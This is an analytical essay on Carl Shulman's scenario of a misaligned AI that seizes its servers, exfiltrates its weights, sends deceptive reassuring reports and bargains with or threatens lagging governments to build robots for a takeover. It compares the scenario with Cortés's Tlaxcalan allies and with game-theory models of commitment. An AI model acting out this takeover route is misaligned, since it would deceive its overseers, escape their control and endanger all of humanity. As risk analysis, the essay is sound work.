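# Conquerors' local alliances as a precedent for deals between misaligned AI and human factions

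## What did Carl Shulman say a misaligned AI could offer human factions?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human governments by force, threat or deception. The researcher Carl Shulman has described a route to takeover in which people help. The AI makes deals with human factions, meaning any group able to bargain for itself, such as a state, a ruler, a party within a state or an armed group. It then uses what they give it to gain power over everyone, including them. As a precedent, Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire (1519–1521), in which local allies did most of the fighting.

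Carl Shulman is a Canadian-American who has worked on existential risk, decision theory and whole brain emulation. His Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Carl Shulman*, lists positions at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an advisory role at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He set out the bargaining argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, released on 26 June 2023, after the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how AIs could concretely disempower humanity if attempts to align them failed.

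Shulman said that if an AI takeover is at all likely, it should not be very hard to outline roughly how one could happen. Patel raised the usual objection that a strong chess program will beat you with moves you cannot foresee. Shulman answered that people can still know that strong players win by building a better position and turning it into a win later. He said people similarly know a good deal about power politics, and can ask how much leverage an AI would have if it bargained as well as an effective human politician, which he regarded as a lower bound on its skill.

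### Acting early or staying hidden

Shulman's scenario starts with many AI systems that would all take over if they saw the chance, and that can coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. He also supposes that they have seized control of the servers they run on, and with it the software people use to train, monitor and restrict them. What happens next depends on when they act.

AIs that wait to take over would need no human allies, because governments and companies would build the means of takeover for their own reasons. People would receive reassuring reports (Shulman speaks of a "Potemkin village") and keep building chip factories, computers and robots. If the great powers distrusted one another enough, they would also build largely automated armies, which would eventually disobey an order.

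Bargaining is relevant to the other scenario, in which AIs act before that industry exists. Shulman suggests they might act early because, if they waited, a later generation of AI could replace them or people could find them out. An AI that acts early has enormous cognitive resources but hardly any physical ones, and it runs on large server farms that people can identify and destroy. Shulman therefore expects secrecy at first, wherever it is possible. An AI that gives up secrecy needs protection, which a human faction with territory and a workforce could supply.

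The one number Shulman gave covers both branches. Later in the conversation, Patel asked him how likely a forcible takeover was. Shulman had described this as the overthrow of the world's governments "by force or by hook or by crook", excluding futures in which humanity freely decides to share its society with AIs. He said he might have put the chance at 10% in the 2000s, but in 2023 he put it at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. That estimate includes every forcible route, even the one where the AIs stay hidden and never make anyone an offer, and he gave no separate figure for bargaining.

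### The deal

The distrust that keeps the great powers from agreeing on precautions would also make some states willing to deal with a misaligned AI. Shulman had argued earlier in the conversation that a major power left out of an AI-driven industrial expansion would be helpless before a rival that had gone through one. A state that is behind in AI and fears the consequences might therefore trade a great deal for access to the most advanced systems.

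In Shulman's example, the United States and its allies are ahead. An AI that controls its own servers copies out its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). It can then offer its services to the leaders of countries "on the outs with the world system", such as North Korea, or to the other great powers, China and Russia.

In Shulman's account, the AI asks a human faction for server farms under its own control, workers to construct robots, and backing while it builds. In return it offers enough technology for the faction to catch up with the leaders. Shulman calls this "a potentially enormous carrot", because an AI at the frontier embodies intellectual property that he thinks may be worth as much as the planet. The AI has almost nothing else at this stage, but it can offer this technology to any faction.

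Shulman concedes that "there obviously would be trust issues" in persuading a government to accept such an offer. In his scenario, the AI addresses them partly by handing over some things early whose benefits the government can verify at once. It can also apply pressure, because if the government declines, the leading powers will continue to pull ahead, or another country or organisation may accept the deal instead. The government then has to choose between a risky partnership and a world in which somebody else has the technology, since it can no longer return to the previous state of affairs.

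In Shulman's account, the AI would make threats along with its offer. If it could inflict mass harm, it would negotiate from a position like that of a nuclear-armed state, and it could promise to spare those who cooperated. He did not think this leverage would be enough for a takeover by itself, but it could hold off countermeasures while the AI and its partners grew stronger.

The partnership is supposed to lead to takeover in stages. The AI first quickly improves its allies' military effectiveness, until attacking them would mean almost certain destruction for the attacker. With attacks deterred, the industrial build-up goes ahead on the allies' territory. This gives the AI the robots and factories it lacked at the start, which it can then use to take over. Its position is now roughly that of the AIs that stayed hidden, except that some people knew they were building for an AI.

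### Patel's "Faustian bargain"

Patel doubted this. He wondered what government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was a good strategy, and he hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a "faustian bargain". But he suggested that the AI could get around this by posing as a human group, such as the yakuza, that wanted a server farm nobody would rent to it.

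"One might hope that," Shulman replied, but he explained why he did not rely on it. The AI could ask why AIs should have to comply with human governance when they had never elected the officials in charge. It could say that it wanted high rewards, or some other goal of its own, and had no intrinsic hostility to keeping humanity alive or to giving its partners a better deal afterwards. Keeping that promise would not require much from a victorious AI, so Shulman considers it "not totally unbelievable". A government that refused the deal would also have to consider that other governments might accept.

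Shulman also asks his listener to imagine a negotiator far better than the most successful human politicians and dealmakers, with much more data about the people it is dealing with and probably a store of stolen secrets. The AI could threaten leaders personally as well as their countries. A head of state might hold out on behalf of the nation but give in when his own life is threatened.

Shulman's reply depends on the number of factions the AI could approach. Patel's hope has to hold for every faction that could supply what the AI needs, and the AI can keep asking. This doesn't show that any particular government would say yes. The part about superhuman persuasion is weaker, because Shulman has to assume the AI would be skilled enough to succeed. He was more guarded a few minutes later, when Patel brought up propaganda from a superhuman chatbot. Shulman said that there is a lot of resistance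 to persuasion and that none of these tools was "a magic weapon". He thought of them as a portfolio, in which persuasion might tip the balance.

Patel himself offered a counterexample from Robert Caro's biographies of Lyndon Johnson. For decades, Johnson convinced southern conservatives that he was their ally and that making him president was the only hope for their cause. They promoted and funded him, and in office he did the opposite of what they had expected. They were shrewd people with long experience of politics, so people don't have to be stupid to back the wrong ally. But Johnson had a lifetime among his patrons to earn their trust, whereas a misaligned AI that had just escaped its developers would approach governments that had good reason to suspect it.

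### The conquistadors

Shulman then turned to the conquest. He said an OpenAI employee had written some analogies for AI using the conquistadors. Very small bands had overthrown large empires or seized enormous territories, and sheer force of arms does not explain how. Their enemies outnumbered them so heavily that the Spaniards would have perished in a direct one-on-one conflict. But their technological edge let them win local battles, gain local allies and become what Shulman calls a "Schelling point" for coalitions, an option that separate parties converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Groups disaffected with the existing power structure allied with the newcomers and overthrew the Aztec Empire. Locals made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that did so, and after the conquest all of those allies "wound up gradually being subjugated as well".

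That is nearly the whole passage. It mentions neither Hernán Cortés, who led the expedition, nor Tlaxcala, the confederation of four city-states that became his most important ally. Shulman uses the example to make it more believable that much of the work of subjugating humanity could fall to "human factions trying to navigate things for themselves". Patel immediately offered the British East India Company as another example.

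As Shulman first described the deal, the AI negotiates with one lagging power at a time, and rivals come in only as a threat. The comparison with conquerors adds that a newcomer could be a focal point for many factions at once. A resentful group that would never challenge the dominant power alone may do so once it expects others to join the same newcomer, and each group that joins makes the decision easier for the next. The newcomer only needs to be strong enough to be worth joining, which takes much less strength than winning alone.

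The employee was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024 and had made this comparison before the interview. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three conquerors who all found allies among the local powers. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and afterwards governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had by 1513 carried out a Portuguese plan to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

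Kokotajlo draws four lessons from these cases about how a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly. It can do so with a minuscule share of the world's resources. Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic cunning need to be better than its opponents', but not by much. It can start with very little knowledge of the place, and it can even be disunited. Cortés, for example, had to defeat an army that the Spanish governor sent to arrest him.

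Kokotajlo thinks technology alone does not explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, even though they knew Mexico far better than any Spaniard. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had acquired in earlier conquests. Applied to AI, this guess leads him to a picture close to Shulman's. He imagines humans fighting "humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who do not.

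Kokotajlo was arguing against a view he had heard from the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. The view was that an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world, so it must either start out as something like a major state or outgrow everyone else for a while. Kokotajlo offers only a few counterexamples, but a few can seriously weaken a claim about what a conqueror must have. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI. He found the third by looking for another success to go with the first two, so the cases are poor evidence of how often such ventures fail.

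By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors, so the winning side was large. The case suggests that a conqueror doesn't have to bring a superior force himself, but someone may still have to supply one. Shulman's AI would be asking human factions to supply it.

A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks has since made the same comparison. It describes rogue AIs that, "like the Conquistadors", ally with factions and play them off one another, strengthening their allies in return for protection and resources. For example, an AI could offer advanced weapons technology to lagging countries that could not otherwise get it. The overview also raises a danger to the recipients that Shulman did not mention when he described the deal: the AI could build backdoors into whatever it supplies, much as the programmer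 Ken Thompson once gave himself hidden access to computers running UNIX. Patel told the Thompson story in the interview to show how AIs might subvert robots that people thought they controlled. The interview and the overview also both mention North Korean cyber-theft and surveillance through phones, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence, but it is unclear who drew on whom. The overview first came out in June 2023, the month of the interview. The version with this passage cites material from that September, and its reference list includes neither Shulman nor Kokotajlo.

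## What did Cortés's local allies do, and what did they get?

Tlaxcala lay about 100 kilometres east of Tenochtitlan, the city of the Mexica. The Mexica had never conquered Tlaxcala, but by 1519 they and their subjects held the land on nearly every side of it. In a letter to the emperor Charles V, which Fitch (2004) reproduces in a teaching collection, Cortés reported the Tlaxcalans' complaint that they had no salt or cotton cloth, because their cold country produced neither and they could not leave it to trade. They said they had put up with this to stay free. Nobody knows how many people lived under the blockade. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, a popular history, gives about 150,000, while Ocon's *La República de Los Indios*, a student thesis, gives 650,000.

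Four kings ruled Tlaxcala together, and two of them had more influence than the others. Maxixcatzin ruled Ocotelolco, which had the main market. Xicotencatl the Elder ruled Tizatlan, but he was old and blind, and his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded the army and held most of the power. The anthropologist Ross Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, argues that these two houses were competing for dominance and would have taken opposite sides on almost any question with two defensible answers, including how to respond to the Spaniards' arrival.

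### War first, then alliance

Cortés already had allies when he came to Tlaxcala, the Totonacs of Cempoala and other towns near the Gulf coast, who paid tribute to the Mexica. While he was in one of these towns, Quiahuiztlan, five of the emperor Moctezuma's tribute collectors arrived. Contreras Martínez (2014), in *La confrontación tlaxcalteca ante la Conquista*, recounts that Cortés ordered the collectors' arrest and told the Totonac lords to pay Moctezuma nothing more. He then let the collectors go with a friendly message for their master. Fitch describes this as Cortés playing both sides until he knew whom to trust. The Totonacs had now defied Moctezuma and needed Cortés to be strong, so they told the towns along his route that his guns killed whomever he chose. Contreras Martínez thinks they exaggerated to make other peoples respect their new protector.

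The Tlaxcalans had reason to be wary of a stranger who travelled with Mexica tributaries and exchanged messages with Moctezuma. According to Ocon, who follows the historian Charles Gibson, the council agreed to answer Cortés politely and attack him anyway. If the attack failed, they could accept the alliance and blame the fighting on somebody else. Cortés's letter fits this account, because he complains that envoys came between battles to say that certain communities had attacked without permission. Hassig is less sure that the council had decided on war. He suggests that it placed a small party in the Spaniards' path to see what they would do, and that the ambush followed because the Spaniards chased the party.

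Cortés and the Tlaxcalans then fought several battles in September 1519. Hassig estimates that Cortés lost more than 45 men and had about 250 left, not all of them fit, with ten wounded horses and dwindling supplies. He concludes that the Tlaxcalans were winning and would have destroyed Cortés if they had kept fighting. Gibson took the older view that they allied with the Spaniards only after a defeat, and in Cortés's letter they submit because nothing they tried had worked. But Cortés's men were close to mutiny, and he was writing to a king who wanted subjects, so Hassig's version seems more likely.

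Tlaxcala stopped fighting while it was winning because its losses were heavy and it had seen how the Spaniards could help it. Armies in central Mexico tried to break the enemy's line and attack through the gap, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen could open the gap, and Tlaxcala had enough men to exploit it. The council ordered Xicotencatl the Younger to stop fighting. He refused, so it told the army to disobey him, and he had to stop when the troops of Ocotelolco and of the allied city of Huejotzingo withdrew. On 23 September the Spaniards entered Tlaxcala as allies.

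The Tlaxcalans soon seem to have used their new ally against Cholula, a city a day's march away that had recently left their side for the Mexica. In October Cortés went there, killed its nobles in a courtyard and installed a new ruler. The Spaniards said they had discovered a plot involving a hidden Mexica army. Hassig finds no evidence of that army and thinks the Tlaxcalans prompted the attack. In his account, it tested Cortés's loyalty, set him against the Mexica for good, returned Cholula to Tlaxcala's side and strengthened Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan ruler with relatives in Cholula. Hassig's case is circumstantial, but it explains why Cortés left the direct road to Tenochtitlan.

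### The Mexica offer of 1520

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, seized Moctezuma and ruled through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove him out, on a night the Spaniards called the *Noche Triste* (sad night). Hassig puts the losses by the time they reached safety at over 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans. Cortés reached Tlaxcalan territory with the survivors on 8 July, unsure how its people would receive them. In his letter, which Fitch also reproduces, he says the first town took them in but sold them food only for gold. Then the lords of Tlaxcala came to console him. They had lost sons and brothers too, and they promised to help him to the death.

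While the Spaniards recovered, envoys arrived from Cuitláhuac, the new Mexica ruler. According to Vázquez Morales's *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca*, they asked Tlaxcala to forget past injuries, join a common defence of the country against the white men, and sacrifice the wounded Spaniards to the gods whose temples they had profaned rather than let them escape. In return, Tlaxcala would have peace with the Mexica, along with salt, cloth, gold and other goods that the Mexica blockade had kept from it. According to a sixteenth-century chronicler cited in Martínez Baracs's *El gobierno indio de la Tlaxcala colonial 1521-1700* (1998), the Mexica also offered to divide equally any territory the two powers conquered together.

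Maxixcatzin warned the council against the envoys' "honeyed and soft words". He said the Mexica wanted friendship for their own benefit, and that it was odd for them to beg for peace as though they were few and had always lost. He predicted that once the Spaniards were dead, the Mexica would break their promises and turn on Tlaxcala. He also argued that the Spaniards were recovering, and that there were enough of them to help Tlaxcala destroy Tenochtitlan and enjoy its wealth. Xicotencatl the Younger spoke for accepting the offer. Maxixcatzin called him a coward and a traitor and pushed him down some steps, and the envoys went home with nothing.

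These speeches come from chronicles written decades later by people who knew who had won. Cortés, who wrote soonest, does not mention Xicotencatl's opposition. But the reasoning attributed to Maxixcatzin makes sense given what Tlaxcala knew in 1520. Tlaxcala had long experience of the Mexica but had known the Spaniards for less than a year, and the Spaniards were too few to threaten it alone. Maxixcatzin doubted that the Mexica would keep their promises but raised no such doubt about the Spaniards. Nobody in the surviving accounts of the debate seems to have asked what the Spaniards would do once the Mexica were gone.

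Tlaxcala also demanded better terms. According to Hassig, its kings renewed the alliance on condition that they receive greater rights and shares, including lordship over Cholula, Huejotzingo and Tepeaca. Vázquez Morales writes that Cortés offered part of everything they conquered, and those three places in particular. In another chronicle, he promises Maxixcatzin that he will be the greatest lord in the new world. Vázquez Morales thinks the real alliance dates from these weeks rather than from September 1519, because by then each side knew what it could get from the other.

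The allies first attacked Tepeaca, where the Mexica had just stationed a strong garrison near Tlaxcala's border. In one chronicler's account, the Tlaxcalan lords compared this to cutting the roots of a tree, because if Tenochtitlan's weaker subjects fell first, nobody could come to its aid. The attack was good strategy for Cortés, and it also removed the most immediate danger to Tlaxcala.

### The army that took Tenochtitlan

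For the final campaign, Tlaxcala sent soldiers, food and the timber for thirteen small warships, which Cortés used to control the lake around Tenochtitlan. Xicotencatl the Younger led an army to the Valley of Mexico, and chroniclers put its size at 60,000 men. A second army, of unstated size, included men from Tlaxcala, Huejotzingo and Cholula. The Acolhua of Texcoco, on the lake's eastern shore, supplied more troops and a base. Their legitimate king was with the Mexica, and Cortés was backing his rival Ixtlilxochitl.

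In his lecture *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, Gibson warns that numbers from this period are always a problem. But even if the chroniclers tripled the size of the first allied army, it alone outnumbered the roughly 1,000 Spaniards by twenty to one. The allies could also leave. After the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards in a battle on 30 June 1521, many allies went home, and nobody punished them.

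The historian Matthew Restall calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a myth of the conquest. David Carballo, an archaeologist who has studied Tlaxcala for two decades, argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press) that crediting only Spanish weapons, skill and courage ignores tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators. Michel Oudijk and Restall also include the porters who carried food and arms, according to the summary of their work in Guzmán Ortiz's *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala* (2021).

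In an earlier book, Hassig goes further, arguing that only the local rulers understood the political system they were working in, so they probably manipulated Cortés more than he manipulated them. He has a good case for Cholula and Tepeaca, although Guzmán Ortiz points out that more than 80% of the book's sources are Spanish. The argument is harder to apply to the spring of 1521, when the balance between the allies was already shifting.

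Maxixcatzin died in the epidemic of late 1520, and his heir was a boy of twelve or thirteen. Cortés knighted the boy in the Spanish manner and had him baptised. Martínez Baracs says it is uncertain whether Cortés chose the heir or only confirmed him, but either way an outsider took part in a Tlaxcalan succession. Because the heir was so young, Xicotencatl the Younger became the strongest man in Tlaxcala, but Cortés hanged him within months.

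Accounts of this execution conflict. Bernal Díaz, a soldier of Cortés who wrote almost sixty years later, says Xicotencatl left his army near Texcoco by night to seize power at home, and Cortés sent men to catch and hang him as a traitor. Others say he had gone back for a woman. Executed Today quotes a report that Xicotencatl's father had advised Cortés to kill him. Cortés's letters mention neither the desertion nor the execution.

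Hassig doubts the charge because a man plotting a coup would hardly have left his army behind, and one in league with the Mexica could have gone to Tenochtitlan. He notes that Cortés already had his ships and a second strong ally in Texcoco, so Cortés depended less on Tlaxcala than a few months earlier. Xicotencatl's rival commander also stood to gain. Hassig infers this explanation from who benefited, but it fits Cortés's lenient treatment of the allies who left in June.

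### After the victory

After Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, Tlaxcala could no longer weigh a Mexica offer against a Spanish one, as it had a year earlier. According to Carballo, the allies also had a different idea from the Spanish of what they had joined. A dominant state in central Mexico taxed its subjects but did not try to run their politics, religion or economy, while Spain was building an empire that tried to run all three. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have expected to take the Mexica's place, or to share it.

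When Cortés divided the country into encomiendas, grants that gave a colonist the labour and tribute of an indigenous community, he left out his allies in Tlaxcala. He told the emperor in 1524 that he had done so "because it may seem that they have some more freedom". In 1535, after a Tlaxcalan embassy to Spain, Charles V promised in a royal writ that neither he nor his heirs would ever separate Tlaxcala from the Crown or grant any part of it to anyone. The province kept an indigenous government, and no Spanish town council ever sat there. Its nobles gained most. Many of them governed, and eight received coats of arms in 1563. Gibson has the impression that at times these nobles were almost exploiting the Spaniards, though he says this was not true of commoners.

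Other privileges meant little in practice, and Gibson judges many of them purely honorific. The Tlaxcalans were supposedly exempt from tribute and from labor outside the province, but they paid tribute every year from 1521 and worked on projects elsewhere, including Puebla's cathedral. Officials called the tribute an "acknowledgement" to spare the feelings of people who considered themselves conquerors. The province owed a fixed 8,000 fanegas of maize a year (about 12,000 bushels), so the burden on each household grew as disease reduced the population.

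Having fought beside the Spaniards did not protect people who kept the old religion. Díaz Serrano's *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* (2012) describes a violent campaign against idolatry from 1527, in which several priests and nobles died. Some of them had distinguished themselves against the Mexica only a few years before.

The town council appealed to the Crown. In 1562 four nobles took a petition to Philip II, complaining that Cortés had promised Tlaxcala several towns and freedom from tribute, and that it had received neither. Three years later the council had seventeen Spanish veterans questioned about Tlaxcala's services, and one of the questions was about the promise. Guzmán Ortiz traces this campaign through further petitions into the 1680s. In response, the king decreed in 1590 that the tribute should not rise for thirty years, but the council was asking for exemption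 again in 1624. The Newberry Library's *Concessions and privileges granted to the Tlaxcalan Indians by the Spanish monarchs* dates from 1732–1808, when the Tlaxcalans were still defending their status.

These petitions are the main evidence for the broken promise, and the people who wrote them stood to gain if it was believed. The petition of 1562 was the first to cite Cortés's promise, more than forty years after he supposedly made it, and its list of towns partly differs from the one in Vázquez Morales. Gibson points out that the Tlaxcalans apparently told Philip nothing about the battles of 1519. One of their illustrated histories shows local people giving Cortés turkeys at the place where he entered the province, but a map by the Otomi, who lived on that frontier and did much of the early fighting, shows Spanish horsemen cutting off heads. Cortés probably made some promise of towns and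 favours, since he badly needed Tlaxcala in 1520, but its exact terms are lost.

By 1600 Tlaxcala was in serious trouble. Spaniards had acquired land there despite royal decrees, and their cattle trampled the crops. Indigenous officials went to prison because they could not pay the tribute, and the government did not function for months. Even so, the province kept its territory together, and in 1793 it won separation from the neighbouring administration of Puebla.

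Shulman's phrase for the allies' fate, "gradually being subjugated", fits this record, and Martínez Baracs calls the fall "subtle and gradual". Kokotajlo's word "betray" fits less well. If Cortés promised Tlaxcala freedom from tribute, the Crown broke that promise almost at once. But the Crown kept the promise not to give Tlaxcala to an encomendero for as long as it ruled, and some of what went wrong happened because the two sides understood the alliance differently. Huejotzingo had also sent soldiers but was still given to a Spanish encomendero. Tlaxcala did better partly because it had contributed more men and partly, as Gibson stresses, because it was unusually good at asking for favorable treatment.

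### Other allies and other conquests

The Purépecha ruler Tangaxuan, whose state in western Mexico had long held off the Mexica, accepted Spanish overlordship in 1522 without a battle and went on governing. In 1530 Nuño de Guzmán, the head of the colonial government, marched in with an army, tortured him for gold and executed him. Tlaxcalans served on Guzmán's western campaign and later listed that service among their merits. Two cases are too few to show that fighting for the Spaniards was safer than submitting peacefully, but Tlaxcala at least had services it could remind the king of.

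Both of the leading Maya powers in highland Guatemala, the Kaqchikel and the K'iche', had sent ambassadors to the Spaniards before Pedro de Alvarado invaded in 1524. He brought thousands of Nahua allies from Mexico and joined the Kaqchikel against the K'iche'. He then demanded so much gold from the Kaqchikel that they soon rose against him. Restall describes the rest of the decade as a brutal civil war, in which the Spaniards used each group against the other and periodically attacked their own allies.

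The same method worked badly in Yucatán. The Spaniards looked for a rivalry like the one between Tlaxcala and the Mexica, but power there was divided among many small dynasties. Alliances with families such as the Pech and the Xiu were often unreliable, and each family controlled only a small area. The Spaniards never gained control of the whole peninsula.

When Manco Inca besieged Cuzco in 1536, during the conquest of Peru, the Spaniards there had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies. The number grew to over 4,000 during the siege, as two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides. Restall thinks Pizarro's forces would probably not have survived without these allies.

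Patel's example, the British East India Company, needed even less from its main ally. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. One of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold his troops back in return for the throne. He became ruler but owed the Company a huge debt, and it removed him in 1760 when he could not keep up the payments. The Company restored him three years later, after falling out with his replacement, and in 1765 it took over collecting Bengal's taxes.

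## Why would a government or faction accept a deal that might be broken?

Shulman told Patel that an AI's promise of good treatment might be true, but that people would find it difficult to know. Even a government that could read the AI's intentions perfectly would face what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to trust because its maker will later be able to break it without consequences.

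*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), is the standard account of why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer is that states hide their strength and bluff. The other part is that they can't always commit to keeping a deal. Suppose a state is weak today but will be strong next year. It would gladly promise to keep its later demands modest to avoid being attacked now, but next year nothing will stop it from demanding more. Its rival therefore attacks now, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

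In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that a rising power can credibly promise everything there is to share today, plus whatever part of the future it could not by then secure by force. A party that will be able to take everything at no loss can therefore credibly promise only what it hands over now. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, patient states go to war if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, they fight when that chance rises by more than 25 percentage points.

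Shulman's deal would itself cause a rise of this kind, because the state's side of the deal is to provide the server farms and robots that make the AI strong. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to Stalin, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help much either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because the one who was shot would be dead.

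A lagging power may accept an unreliable promise from the AI if the alternatives look worse, even though all of this seems to favour refusing. Fearon's threatened state can attack to stop its rival's rise, but a lagging power may have no such option. If it turns the AI away, the AI can go to another government. The leading states may offer the lagging power something for refusing, but they have a commitment problem too, because once the danger has passed they will still be ahead and no longer need its cooperation. Maxixcatzin made much the same objection to the Mexica offer of 1520.

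### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a state gets 100 if every state refuses the AI's deal and 20 if it refuses but another accepts. If it accepts, it gets 80 if the AI keeps its word and 0 if the AI betrays it. Let p be the state's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the AI keeping its word, and let q be the probability that some other state accepts. Accepting is worth 80p on average, and refusing is worth 100(1 − q) + 20q, or 100 − 80q. The state should therefore accept when 80p > 100 − 80q, or p > 1.25 − q.

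If q is 0.9, the state should accept whenever p is above 0.35, even if it thinks betrayal is more likely than not. If q is 0.5, p must be above 0.75. If q is 0.1, p would have to be above 1.15, which is impossible, so the state should refuse however much it trusts the AI. Every state does best if they all refuse, but a state that expects somebody else to give in may have good reason to give in first.

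q can be high even if no particular state is reckless. If ten other states each have an independent 10% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The threshold for trust is then about 0.60.

Shulman's AI would also hand over some benefits early. Suppose these are worth 20 and the state keeps them even after a betrayal. Accepting is now worth 80p + 20, and the threshold falls to p > 1 − q.

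| Chance that another state accepts (q) | Trust needed (p) | Trust needed with an upfront benefit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | impossible | 0.90 |

The model treats q as fixed, but the other states are making the same calculation. If they all have p = 0.6, each should accept if it expects the rest to accept and refuse if it expects them to refuse, so their expectations of one another can matter more than their views of the AI.

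The model also leaves out what happens when several states accept. The payoff of 80 is plausible for an only ally, but an AI with many allies needs each one less. In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray model an unwelcome party who offers contracts to several people, each of whose fallback gets worse as more of the others sign. He can still sign them up even when they don't fail to coordinate. In one version, he makes good offers to several people at once and then approaches the others one at a time. An AI might likewise treat its first allies generously, and later allies could infer little about their own prospects from that treatment.

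A leader's interests may also differ from his country's. Powell describes a ruling faction that chooses a war the country would be better off avoiding, because fighting improves the faction's chance of staying in power. A deal with an AI could appeal to a ruler for the same reason. Suppose he expects to lose office soon and so values universal refusal at only 40. At q = 0.1 he should accept if p is above about 0.48, although no amount of trust would justify the deal for his country.

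### What could make an AI keep its word?

Betraying one ally would frighten off potential allies, but this deters the AI only while it still needs more of them.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He expects their power to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, as developers add data and computing power and as AIs improve other AIs. Jumps are more dangerous than gradual shifts, during which rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain. He also points out that some likely subjects of negotiation, such as an off-switch or a right to self-improvement, would themselves shift power, as the Finnish islands would have done. If war came, the two sides would struggle to limit it. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory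 to match the human ones, so there would be few focal points at which each side could expect the other to stop.

Goldstein gives good reasons for a low p. But he mostly treats humanity as one party that faces war if bargaining fails. A single faction also has to worry about other factions, so it could agree to terms that humanity as a whole should reject. It could try to protect itself by delivering the server farms in small instalments and stopping at the first sign of cheating. This works only until the instalment that makes the AI independent, and the AI has a strong incentive to hide which instalment that is.

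*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026, first circulated in 2025) is more hopeful. The AI in its model cares nothing for people and is too strong for any government to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move to a rival's area and take their productive capacity with them. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". If the AI steals everything, it gets a large amount S once and a small amount s in every later period, because people have left. If it skims, taking only part, people stay and it gets a moderate amount T every period. Skimming gets the AI at least as much overall if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, δ has to be at least 0.5.

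Thompson then considers a case without rivals. The inequality stays the same, because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce, so a patient AI taxes them instead of ruining them. In his bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, and a sufficiently patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

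This is less reassuring for an AI's ally than it seems, because a government cannot move its territory to a rival AI and would already have given its partner the factories. Restraint is also much weaker than keeping a promise. Thompson's AI never trades honestly while the relationship continues, because skimming or taxing always yields more, and he accepts that an AI without rivals might enslave people.

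The larger difficulty is that the AI has to want what people produce. Once robots can do the work, it may get as much after people leave as it would by skimming from them. If so, s is at least as large as T in Thompson's terms, and the inequality fails however patient the AI is. Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit any incidental harm. But it might still want the land and energy that people use.

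*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a model around this dependence. Mutualism means that both sides are better off than they would be without each other. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than they were before AI only if x < (1 − θ) + γ, where x is the share of resources that would restore their old standard of living, 1 − θ is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on their cooperation, and γ is the fraction they could make it lose if bargaining failed. Suppose people need 10% of resources, the AI could produce 95% of its output without them, and they could make it lose another 3%. Their leverage is 5% + 3% = 8%, less than the 10% they need. If the AI's output grows while the damage they can do stays the same, γ shrinks.

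Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that AI will depend less on people as it grows more capable. This is nearly true by construction in Shulman's scenario, because the human ally is helping to build its own replacement. Mohseni compares people to the horses and mules of the United States, whose numbers collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

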